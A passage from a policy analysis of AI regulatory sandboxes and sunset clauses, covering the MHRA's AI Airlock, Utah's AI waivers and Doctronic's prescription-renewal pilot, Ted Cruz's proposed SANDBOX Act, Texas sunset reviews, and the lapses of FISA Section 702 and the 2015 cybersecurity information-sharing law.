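By late 2026 the Airlock had informed several documents, but it is hard to trace a rule to it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page says that the programme's reports are not formal guidance. The phase 2 report ends with 31 recommendations, thirteen of them for the MHRA, including one to write change control plans into law. Draft legislation that did so had already appeared on 8 May 2026, a month before the report, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The MHRA had been working on such plans with foreign regulators for some time, so it would probably have proposed them without the Airlock. The draft leaves out the lowest-risk devices and most laboratory tests, including PANProfiler.

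The MHRA has also published guidance on products like TORTUS. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a doctor to review are not regulated as medical devices. This answers the question TORTUS brought to the Airlock, though the Airlock may not have prompted the guidance. But a tool's status depends on the use its maker intends, and the Airlock had found that a tool's notes can go beyond that use. The MHRA advises users to think carefully about safe use, which leaves hospitals to manage the problem the Airlock measured.

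A third route is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent panel that the MHRA set up and that drew on the Airlock's findings. In September 2026 it recommended staged authorisation, in which a new AI model would start under close supervision and be cleared for wider use if it performed well. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, so the influence of the Airlock's seven products on its recommendations is unknown. The government has yet to respond formally.

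Woodnewton, the research agency that the MHRA hired to evaluate phase 2, found participants very satisfied with how it ran. Their main complaint was that they wanted clearer guidance from it. Some also found the workshops too theoretical, and the Airlock's technical experts thought that testing should last six to twelve months instead of about five. Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a regulator learned anything, but the complaint about guidance is informative because it comes from people who liked the programme.

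### Helping firms or answering questions

Both sandboxes choose among volunteers, a weakness China's pilots also had. This selection is a serious problem for the FCA, because its evaluators want to know whether the sandbox itself makes firms succeed. It matters less for some of the MHRA's questions. One note-taking tool, even from an unusual company, can show that such tools can exceed their stated purpose, but not how often they do, so the 39% isn't an estimate for the whole market.

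A sandbox's purpose also affects which results its regulator has reason to hope for. The FCA reported that 90% of the firms that completed the first round of tests were heading towards a wider launch. A regulator that presents launches as its achievement may be slow to notice a product that should not have launched. The MHRA gives its participants no approval, so it has less reason to be lenient. Its participants still have a stake in the results, since the makers of note-taking tools are better off if their products are not regulated. TORTUS's results went against that interest, which makes them more believable.

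A weakness of the MHRA's approach is that a regulator can study questions for years without changing a rule. The MHRA (2026) announced in April that the Airlock would receive £3.6 million over three years, and a third phase opened in October to study how to monitor devices after they go on sale. A simple check would be to count how many of its thirteen recommendations to itself the MHRA has carried out when the funding ends in 2029.

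## Utah's AI waivers and the proposed federal SANDBOX Act

Britain's sandboxes mostly help firms work within existing rules. Utah goes further, because its officials sign agreements not to enforce particular laws against an AI company for a limited time. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for similar relief from federal regulations. Utah's programme has a short record, while the federal one is still only a bill, though its text shows who would control the experiments.

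### How Utah grants a waiver

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. Government Technology reports that the office opened in July 2024. The law also created a research programme, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, and required the office to choose from time to time which areas of AI policy the laboratory will study, known as its "learning agenda". The office may consult state agencies, industry, universities and other experts, but it makes the choice itself.

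A company that wants relief from a state law applies for a regulatory mitigation agreement, Utah's name for a waiver. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, can monitor the risks, and has limited the test to suit those risks. It must also show that the product's potential benefits to consumers "may outweigh" the risks of relaxing the law. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since almost any useful product might do more good than harm.

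The office then negotiates terms with the company and the agency that enforces the law in question. The agreement lists the laws the state will relax, the safeguards, what the company must tell its customers, and what it must report. Every other law still applies. The first term can last up to twelve months, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

The office is supposed to report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year on the learning agenda, its findings and any laws it recommends. The chapter of state law that authorizes the program expires on 1 July 2027 unless the legislature renews it, so legislators will probably have to decide in the session that starts in January.

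### What House Bill 320 changed

The legislature had already amended the scheme once. House Bill 320, from the Utah Legislature (2026), took effect on 6 May 2026.

| Subject | 2024 law | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Office had to consider how useful the product was to its learning agenda | No such duty in the statute |
| Limits on users and area | Each agreement had to set them | Each agreement may set them |
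| Extensions | One, of 12 months | Up to two, of 12 months each |
| Benchmarks | Office had to set them with participants | Duty deleted |
| Audits | Not required | Office must audit participants regularly |
| Unclear laws | No special procedure | "Joint interpretation agreements" state how a law applies to a product |
| Yearly report | Agenda, findings, recommended laws | Also lists the agreements signed |

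Joint interpretation agreements are a sensible addition, since a company that only needs to know what a law means doesn't need a waiver from it. Audits should also help, because the office would otherwise depend on what companies tell it. The other changes loosen the scheme. A waiver can now last three years instead of two, and the statute no longer ties it to a question the office has chosen to study. The office can still refuse an application from which it would learn nothing, but the law no longer requires it to consider this.

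### A chatbot for teenagers

The office chose mental health as its first topic. One of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes an app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. An app that counsels unhappy teenagers could easily end up providing therapy, which requires a licence. Under the 2024 law, the office could offer such a company a smaller fine, or time to correct a violation before it paid a penalty.

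In March 2025 Utah's legislature passed House Bill 452, which drew on the office's work on mental health. The law requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information. It is the clearest case of Utah's programme leading to a new law for the public.

The trial itself can't have contributed much, because at most eight months passed between the opening of the office and the vote, and an agreement normally runs for twelve. The office probably learned more from talking to therapists and companies than from watching an app in use. No figures on users, errors or harms under ElizaChat's agreement seem to have been published. A finding did reach legislators who changed the law, but it came from ordinary policy research, which Utah could have done without waiving anything.

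### What Doctronic asked for

The prescription agreement is much better documented. Doctronic, which runs a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors for $39, asked Utah to let its software renew prescriptions for long-term medicines. In its proposal, the company argued that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors, and that renewals waste the time of the doctors they have.

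Its main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed the Department of Commerce, and Deseret News (2026) repeated the 99% figure when the state announced the pilot. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint differs from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood thinner, so the study provided little evidence about renewals.

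The contract is *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient opens an account, proves who they are, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription with a different dose.
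3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests.
4. It either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The software can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the permitted list has 191 drugs, ranging from vitamins and melatonin to antidepressants, blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

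In return, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the software's renewals as practising without a licence. It also waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records. Clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber and never deal with the patient will not be disciplined for that role. Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply, and patients keep the right to sue. The software must tell each patient that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the office.

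### Three phases without a pass mark

Doctors check less and less of the software's work as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

This is a sensible order, but under the agreement the software moves to the next stage after a set number of patients, whatever the results. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no numerical targets for them. State officials can stop the pilot if they dislike the results, but no one defined in advance what a bad result would be.

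The third phase's sampling could also miss rare mistakes. If the software renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were unsafe, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. Pharmacists might catch some that the sample misses, since under the agreement they are told which renewals came from AI.

The software may also change between phases. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to improve the software continuously and to use results to train the AI. The version that renews prescriptions alone in the third phase could therefore be quite different from the one that doctors checked in the first. In the British medical regulator's Airlock, a team wrote a plan for such updates, with tests that each one must pass. The Utah agreement has no equivalent, and an update does not send the software back to an earlier phase.

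### What the pilot has found

The office published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, when the service had been live for about three months. By then the office had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases in which its doctors and software disagreed, and none was above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most measures of them to later phases.

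The absence of serious incidents is encouraging, but the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had covered at most 250 patients. Even if none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of patients. That rate would be for the software and a doctor together, because a doctor had approved every renewal.

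Fierce Healthcare later reported figures for the first five months, based on a small sample and supplied by the reviewing doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with it 91% of the time, and 97% after a second review. If the second review covered only the disagreements, it could only have raised the agreement rate. The doctors also saw the AI's decision as they reviewed each case, and people tend to go along with a recommendation in front of them. A better test would have doctors decide first and then see the AI's answer.

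*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so 91% may be close to the best anyone could expect. The slides also describe the software as generally too cautious. That is the safer way to be wrong, but a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills because the software was too cautious is still worse off. The headline 91% combines renewals and refusals, but the agreement requires separate figures for each, which would show how the errors are split between them.

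### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises on doctors' licences, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Doctronic's proposal, however, had promised to share its results with the board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which somebody should check for new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board also considered itself best placed to judge whether renewals met the standard of care.

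The office and the Division of Professional Licensing replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that they invited the board to discuss the monthly reports. Their reply was a good answer for the first phase, but it did not address the later phases, which are the point of the pilot and in which the software acts before any doctor reviews the renewal.

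Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised a different problem in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The contract preserves the right to sue, but a malpractice claim usually depends on showing that a clinician fell below a professional standard, and the only clinician involved here may be someone whose name appears on a form.

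The state responded to some of this. The slides for the board list several changes to the pilot: an outside check of the company's data, clearer terms on liability, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, and the removal of one drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office also considered whether the software should have access to records from a patient's usual doctor. It compared the pilot with ordinary renewals, in which doctors often decide on limited information too. A new advisory group includes Mello, clinicians, a state legislator and a partner in an investment firm.

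No federal agency has objected to Utah's AI prescription pilot. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own laws, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene. A company that built a business on the pilot could lose that business if the agency changed its position.

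### From renewals to first prescriptions

The changes to the prescription pilot show a feedback loop working on a small scale, in which officials received evidence and complaints and altered the contract in response. The pilot has not yet changed the law for everyone else. House Bill 320 can't be counted as a result of it, because legislators settled the bill's text in early March 2026, only about two months after the state announced the pilot. The office's slides list four ways Utah might regulate medical AI in the long run, all still hypotheses, including supervision by a doctor and a licence like a doctor's, with training and a monitored "digital residency".

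Meanwhile, the office asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. In October 2026 it signed agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). In one of the new pilots, AI issues initial prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The others cover refills and plans for pelvic floor therapy.

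Moving from renewals to first prescriptions within a year is quick, given that the office had put off most of its measures of benefit. Acne is a fairly mild condition to start with, though some acne drugs can harm a fetus. The state seems to have learned from the first pilot, because the new pilots have outside evaluators from the beginning, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

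A better test of whether Utah's pilots inform its laws will come in 2027. Doctronic's first twelve months ended in October 2026, and the legislature must soon decide whether to keep the office. The experiment will have worked if legislators use the pilot's results to write a general rule on AI renewals or to drop the idea. If the office only extends the waiver, Doctronic will keep a privilege that its competitors don't have, and the law will not change.

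### What the SANDBOX Act would do

Cruz introduced the bill in September 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme, and its Director would have a year to set it up. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would open it to anyone under federal jurisdiction who has a US business or plans to start one, regardless of size. The Director could also apply for any waiver that would advance AI in the United States, and companies could then ask to use it.

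The SANDBOX Act would cover regulations, guidance and agencies' published answers to frequently asked questions. It would include regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not statutes. A rule that isn't about AI, such as one on aircraft maintenance or debt collection, would qualify if it obstructed an AI product.

An application would go through these steps:

1. The applicant names each rule it wants waived and explains the benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plans to reduce them.
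2. Within 14 days, the Director sends a copy to each agency responsible for one of the rules.
3. The agency has 90 days to approve or refuse, and can ask for 30 more.
4. If the agency does not answer in time, the Director presumes that it has no objection and may go ahead.
5. An applicant whom the agency refuses can appeal to the Director, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the agency.
6. The applicant signs an agreement with the Director and the head of the agency.

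An agency that didn't respond could therefore lose control of its own rule in about four and a half months, even if it had asked for the extension. The head of an overruled agency would still have to sign the agreement, which might give the agency some leverage, though not much, because the President can dismiss most agency heads.

Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The Director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken its agreement. Companies would report harmful incidents within 72 hours and file three general reports in each two-year term. The programme would end twelve years after it began.

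The Director would report to Congress every year on the waivers, the number of consumers affected, and any benefits and harms. Each May, the Director would also send a separate list of rules that Congress should repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. The Director could add any other rule "for any reason". Congress would consider the list under a fast procedure that gives a committee ten legislative days before it loses control of the resolution.

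On paper, the SANDBOX Act's feedback loop is more complete than Utah's, because it includes a date, a recommendation and something close to a guaranteed vote. But it is designed to pass on findings that favor loosening rules. The message must explain why each rule on its list of waivers should be amended or repealed, and do the same for rules that agencies had refused to waive. The bill has no comparable process for speeding up a stricter rule after a trial goes badly. An amendment could tighten a rule, but the bill does not require the Director to look for cases where that is needed.

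The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2750*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no later action as of May 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Cruz would have to reintroduce it.

### Trojan horse or guardrails

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the bill would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group quoted in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, expects sweetheart deals in which the White House would trade waivers for the support of the largest companies.

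When introducing the bill, Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox is "not a free pass" because people who use AI must still follow the same laws as everyone else (quoted in *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* adds that the bill guards against health and safety risks and fraud. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* describes the waivers as temporary and subject to extra oversight and reporting.

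The bill is broad, as its critics say, but Cruz is right that consumers could still sue for damages and that companies would have to warn them about the test. Still, a waiver would exempt a company from rules that others must follow, and it could last ten years, which is a long time for something described as temporary.

The bill's safeguards also have gaps. Agencies would weigh risks to health and safety, risks of economic damage, and risks of unfair or deceptive practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. If biased software rejected a job applicant, the harm would probably fall outside the first two categories and might be hard to fit into the third.

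The fear of sweetheart deals can't be tested before the programme exists, but it is reasonable, because the bill would let one White House official, the Director, apply for waivers, renew them and decide appeals. If an agency refused one of the Director's own applications, the Director would write a statement answering the agency's reasons and then rule on whether that statement was good enough.

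### Who controls the experiment

A waiver can lead to regulatory capture if the company that holds it controls some part of the experiment. Utah's waivers and the proposed SANDBOX Act give that control to different people.

| | Utah | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | Office picks topics, but the company writes the proposal | Applicant or Director picks the rule to waive |
| Who has to prove the case | Company, to a low standard | Applicant at first, then any agency that wants to refuse |
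| Who gathers the data | Company, with outside checks added later | Company |
| Who receives the data | Office monthly, legislators yearly | Director three times in two years, Congress yearly |
| Who can end the trial | Office or company, at any time | Director, if the company breaks its agreement and does not correct it |

Doctronic's proposal became part of its contract, so the company wrote the safety plan and chose the measures. It also chose the question, which was whether AI can renew prescriptions as well as doctors do. An official who started from the problem of late refills might have asked which remedy works best. A footnote in the proposal cites an American Medical Association article on a much simpler remedy, in which doctors renew long-term prescriptions once a year and save up to two hours a day. The pilot does not compare the AI with that remedy, because the company had no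 reason to test it and the state did not ask.

Under the federal bill, companies would choose which rules to test, and none would apply to make a rule stricter. Congress would therefore receive evidence only about relaxing rules, and only from firms that had volunteered. Utah's office could correct for this by inviting doctors or patients' groups to propose their own pilots. The October agreements with two hospital systems are a step in that direction, because hospitals bear the consequences when a tool doesn't work.

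The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new product. In Utah, the office can refuse or cancel a waiver without giving reasons, even when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency refusing a waiver would have to explain, within four months at most, how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why a partial waiver would not solve the problem. An understaffed agency facing fifty applications would find it much easier to approve them or not respond. Sponsors might reply that agencies can otherwise delay a request for years. That is a fair complaint, but the bill could have addressed it by letting applicants go to court after a deadline.

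Both schemes leave the company to gather most of the data, and Utah's first reports show why that is a problem even when everyone is honest. Doctronic counted the disagreements and rated how dangerous they were. It must report harm to a patient only if the company learns of it, and a patient who is hospitalized may never tell an app. Matching the pilot's patients with pharmacy and hospital records would find more of these cases. Under the federal bill, the agency whose rule was waived would be told about incidents, but the company's regular reports would go to the Director and not automatically to the agency.

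Utah's strongest protection against capture is the office's power to stop a trial without proving a breach. But the people who hold this power also recruited the company, and the Department of Commerce titled its news release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, even though the contract says that it is not an endorsement. Officials who have promoted a deal in public may find it hard to cancel. The medical board had less at stake in the pilot's success, but it could only write a letter.

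The federal bill is much weaker on ending waivers early. The Director could revoke a waiver only if a company had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach within 30 days, a period the Director could extend. Unless the agreement said otherwise, a product that injured people could stay on the market until the two-year waiver expired, as long as its maker followed the agreement. Agencies could prevent this by refusing to sign any agreement without a stopping rule, such as a number of injuries at which the waiver ends. Utah could do the same for companies that receive waivers after Doctronic, and the number would be easier to agree on before a company has customers.

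## Sunset clauses in Texas and in US security law

Utah's AI office will close on 1 July 2027 unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses like this one are much older than sandboxes. Texas has put expiry dates on its agencies since 1977, and a permanent staff reviews each agency before its date arrives. Congress has also put expiry dates on important security laws, but without comparable review, and two of those laws lapsed in 2025 and 2026.

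### What changes when a law expires by default

Repealing an ordinary federal law takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Anyone who controls one of those steps can keep the law in force by doing nothing. A sunset clause gives this advantage to the law's opponents, because a renewal has to pass the same steps. When the first Congress debated an import tax, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a repeal, and Congress adopted the sunset clause.

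Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) retells that debate and explains why legislators might want laws that expire. New risks frighten people, and legislators often have to act before they know much. A temporary law lets them act now and decide again when they are calmer and better informed. It also makes lobbyists come back, so legislators can punish any who misled them the first time. Today's majority can also use an expiring law to force a later legislature to take up a subject.

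An expiry date also changes what a law is worth to the people who lobby over it. Suppose a law brings a company a benefit *v* each year, and the company values next year's benefit at δ times this year's. If nobody expects a repeal or a renewal, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ), and a law that lasts *n* years is worth

*v* × (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ)

With *v* at $1 million and δ at 0.9, the permanent law is worth $10 million, a twelve-year law about $7.2 million and a three-year law about $2.7 million. The company should spend less to win the shorter law, but it has to spend again at each renewal. Gersen thinks the lower price may let smaller groups compete, but doesn't claim to know whether total lobbying would rise or fall. The timing of lobbying is easier to predict, because opponents have little reason to attack a three-year law in its second year when they can wait for the third.

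Gersen admits that legislators may ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit meant to encourage hiring even though economists had found that it had little or no influence on employers. Expiry dates can also distort the evidence. A company that expects a rule to lapse may put off expensive changes, which makes the rule look ineffective, while a company with a temporary tax break may rush to use it, which makes the break look more effective than it is. Legislators would then drop some rules that work and keep some benefits that don't. Kysar (2011) goes further and argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

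Ranchordás expects a legal experiment to have a set duration, stated objectives, evaluation criteria and representative participants. A sunset clause alone sets only the duration, so a temporary law can run for ten years and reach its end date with no comparison group and no agreed test of success.

### How Texas reviews an agency

The Texas legislature created its process partly because the public saw agencies as inefficient and intrusive, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The Sunset Advisory Commission has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, and its own staff of evaluators. A review goes like this:

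1. State law sets a date on which the agency will close, typically twelve years after the legislature last continued it.
2. Before that date, the staff evaluates the agency and publishes recommendations.
3. The commission hears public testimony and settles on a package of changes.
4. The legislature debates a bill that would continue the agency with those changes. The bill gets the usual committee hearings and votes.
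5. The governor signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law unsigned.
6. If the bill fails, the agency closes, though it can carry on for up to a year, or another agency takes over its work.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021) describes the last step. The one-year grace period gives the agency's customers and staff time to make other arrangements.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their work. About one review in fourteen ended in outright abolition, and about one in six in abolition of either kind. After most reviews, the agency continues with reforms. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law, a much better record of turning findings into rules than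 any of the AI sandboxes has so far.

The evidence on savings is weaker. The commission reports $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1977, or about $23 million a year, which is small for a state as large as Texas. It also reports a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. The commission produced these estimates itself, and they don't show which changes the legislature would have made anyway. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) projects that the latest round, with 100 changes to statutes and 106 instructions to agency managers, will cost $1.8 million over two years and save more than $135 million over five. Those savings would equal about an eighth of the total claimed since 1977, so the projection would be worth checking against actual spending.

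In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports on a 2025 study with T. Jones that compared sunset laws across states. Laws that set expiry dates for agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the size of the gains varied widely between states. The dates became symbolic where legislators renewed agencies out of habit. The study doesn't show that the laws caused the gains, because states that take their reviews seriously may also be well run in other ways.

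Texas's process has also attracted lobbyists. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government. An agency's bill must pass for the agency to survive, so it is a convenient place to attach other measures. The foundation would drop the "must pass" provision. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* more neutrally describes the review as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature influence over agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the executive.

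### Why other states gave up

The first state sunset law dates from 1976, and about half the states soon passed some version. Gersen reports that general sunset reviews quickly fell out of favour. Agencies spent much effort preparing for review, legislative committees spent more conducting it, and the benefits seemed small. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed that legislatures had abolished only trivial regulations that they would have repealed anyway.

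Texas probably avoided some of this because full-time staff do the reviews and the schedule spreads them over twelve years. In September 2021 the schedule listed 129 agencies, or about 21 for each two-year budget period, and in 2024–25 the staff evaluated only 13. A legislature that put a two-year expiry date on every AI bill, with no staff to review them, would repeat the mistake other states made in the 1970s.

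### Section 702 and the deadline that did nothing

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies require American companies, without a warrant, to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages to and from Americans this way, and the main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search for those.

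Congress renewed the law in 2024 for two years. In April 2026 it passed only a ten-day extension, after what Guariglia called a middle-of-the-night standoff over warrants (*Keep Pushing*, 2026). Another extension kept the law in force into June. On 11 June the House failed to pass a further one (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the next day the law lapsed for the first time.

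Privacy was only part of the reason Section 702 lapsed. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. The dispute also involved two demands unrelated to how well the surveillance worked. According to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), Democrats refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting director of national intelligence, and President Trump tied the renewal to an election bill.

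Very little happened when the law expired. A special court approves the collection for a year at a time, and it had done so in March 2026. The law lets the collection continue until that approval runs out, so companies still had to comply. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, and that some lawmakers worried companies might go to court and stop cooperating. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by News From The States, thought some lawmakers were raising such fears to win a multi-year renewal.

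*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a good explanation of why the deadline had so little effect. Its model predicts that renewal depends less on the temporary law than on whether a few key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without it. In June 2026 the alternative to renewal was about nine more months of the same surveillance, which almost everyone could accept.

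The next real deadline is therefore March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November nobody had decided whether to include the restoration in the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes privacy advocates who accuse two senior Democrats of trying to pass the renewal before the newly elected members arrive.

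The expiry date still has some value. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, a law journal note, argues that surveillance powers tend to grow and become entrenched, and that expiry makes Congress debate them. Congress debated warrants in 2026, which it might not have done without the expiry date. But the court's yearly check covers whether the procedures are lawful, and no body like the Texas commission recommends whether to keep the law.

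### The cybersecurity law everyone wants to keep

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. The dates below come from Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

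| Date | What Congress did | Bill that carried it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let the law expire | None |
| 12 November 2025 | Revived it until 30 January 2026 | Bill to reopen the government |
| 3 February 2026 | Revived it until 30 September, days after it had expired again | Funding bill |
| September 2026 | Extended it to 11 December | Stopgap funding bill |

Each new expiry date matched the government's budget timetable. Hardly anybody in Congress wants the law to end. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously to renew it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, is blocking the renewal because he wants it to include an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech. Because the law expires, he can hold out for the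 amendment just by refusing a vote on renewal, whereas under a permanent law he would have had to persuade both houses to adopt it.

Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked for the defence bill to renew the law for another ten years. They argued that defenders have to share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not.

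The lapses did some harm, though apparently not much. Companies kept sharing information in autumn 2025, but they had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. That fits *After the sunset*, which argues that a temporary law can still affect behaviour after it expires. A count of the threat reports that companies shared before, during and after the lapse would be much better evidence than one executive's impression.

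Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example by covering attacks in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators review a law, but this one has led Congress to pass short extensions of the old wording without reviewing it, while arguing about something else.

### Choosing the terms of an expiry date

| | Texas agencies | Section 702 | 2015 cybersecurity law |
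|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Usually 12 years | Two years from 2024, then days or weeks | Ten years, then months |
| Reviewer before expiry | Commission with staff | Court checks legality yearly | No equivalent of the commission |
| What happens at expiry | Up to a year to wind down | Collection continues until court approval ends | Legal protection ends |
| Who lobbies at renewal | Groups with items to attach | Intelligence officials and privacy groups | Business groups, against one senator's condition |

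Twelve years is too long for a rule about what AI models can do, since at the doubling times METR has measured, the models' time horizons would grow between 11-fold and 100-fold in just two years. Twelve years may be fine for the office that enforces the rule. But very short terms make a law less likely to last. Suppose a law has an 80% chance of winning each renewal. A two-year law needs four renewals to last ten years, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A five-year law needs one renewal, so its chance is 80%. Short terms also leave little time to gather evidence, since the evaluators may have to report within a year of the rule taking effect. A legislature could ask for an evaluation every year and let the law expire after five.

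The law should specify at the start who will evaluate the rule and what data they will use, because nobody can collect a baseline later. For a rule on AI in clinics, the baseline might be error counts from before the rule began, both from clinics it covers and from clinics it doesn't. Reporting should continue for a year or so after the rule ends, so that legislators can see what effect the lapse had.

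Companies that have relied on a law need time to adjust when it expires. Texas gives its agencies up to a year to wind down, and a similar period would suit a hospital that had built its procedures around an AI waiver. But the 2026 surveillance lapse shows how a long wind-down weakens a deadline, so the period should be long enough to replace a system and short enough that Congress doesn't forget the deadline. Setting the expiry date away from the end of the budget year also helps, because a renewal due then is likely to be added to a funding bill.

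### Sunset and sunrise clauses for AI

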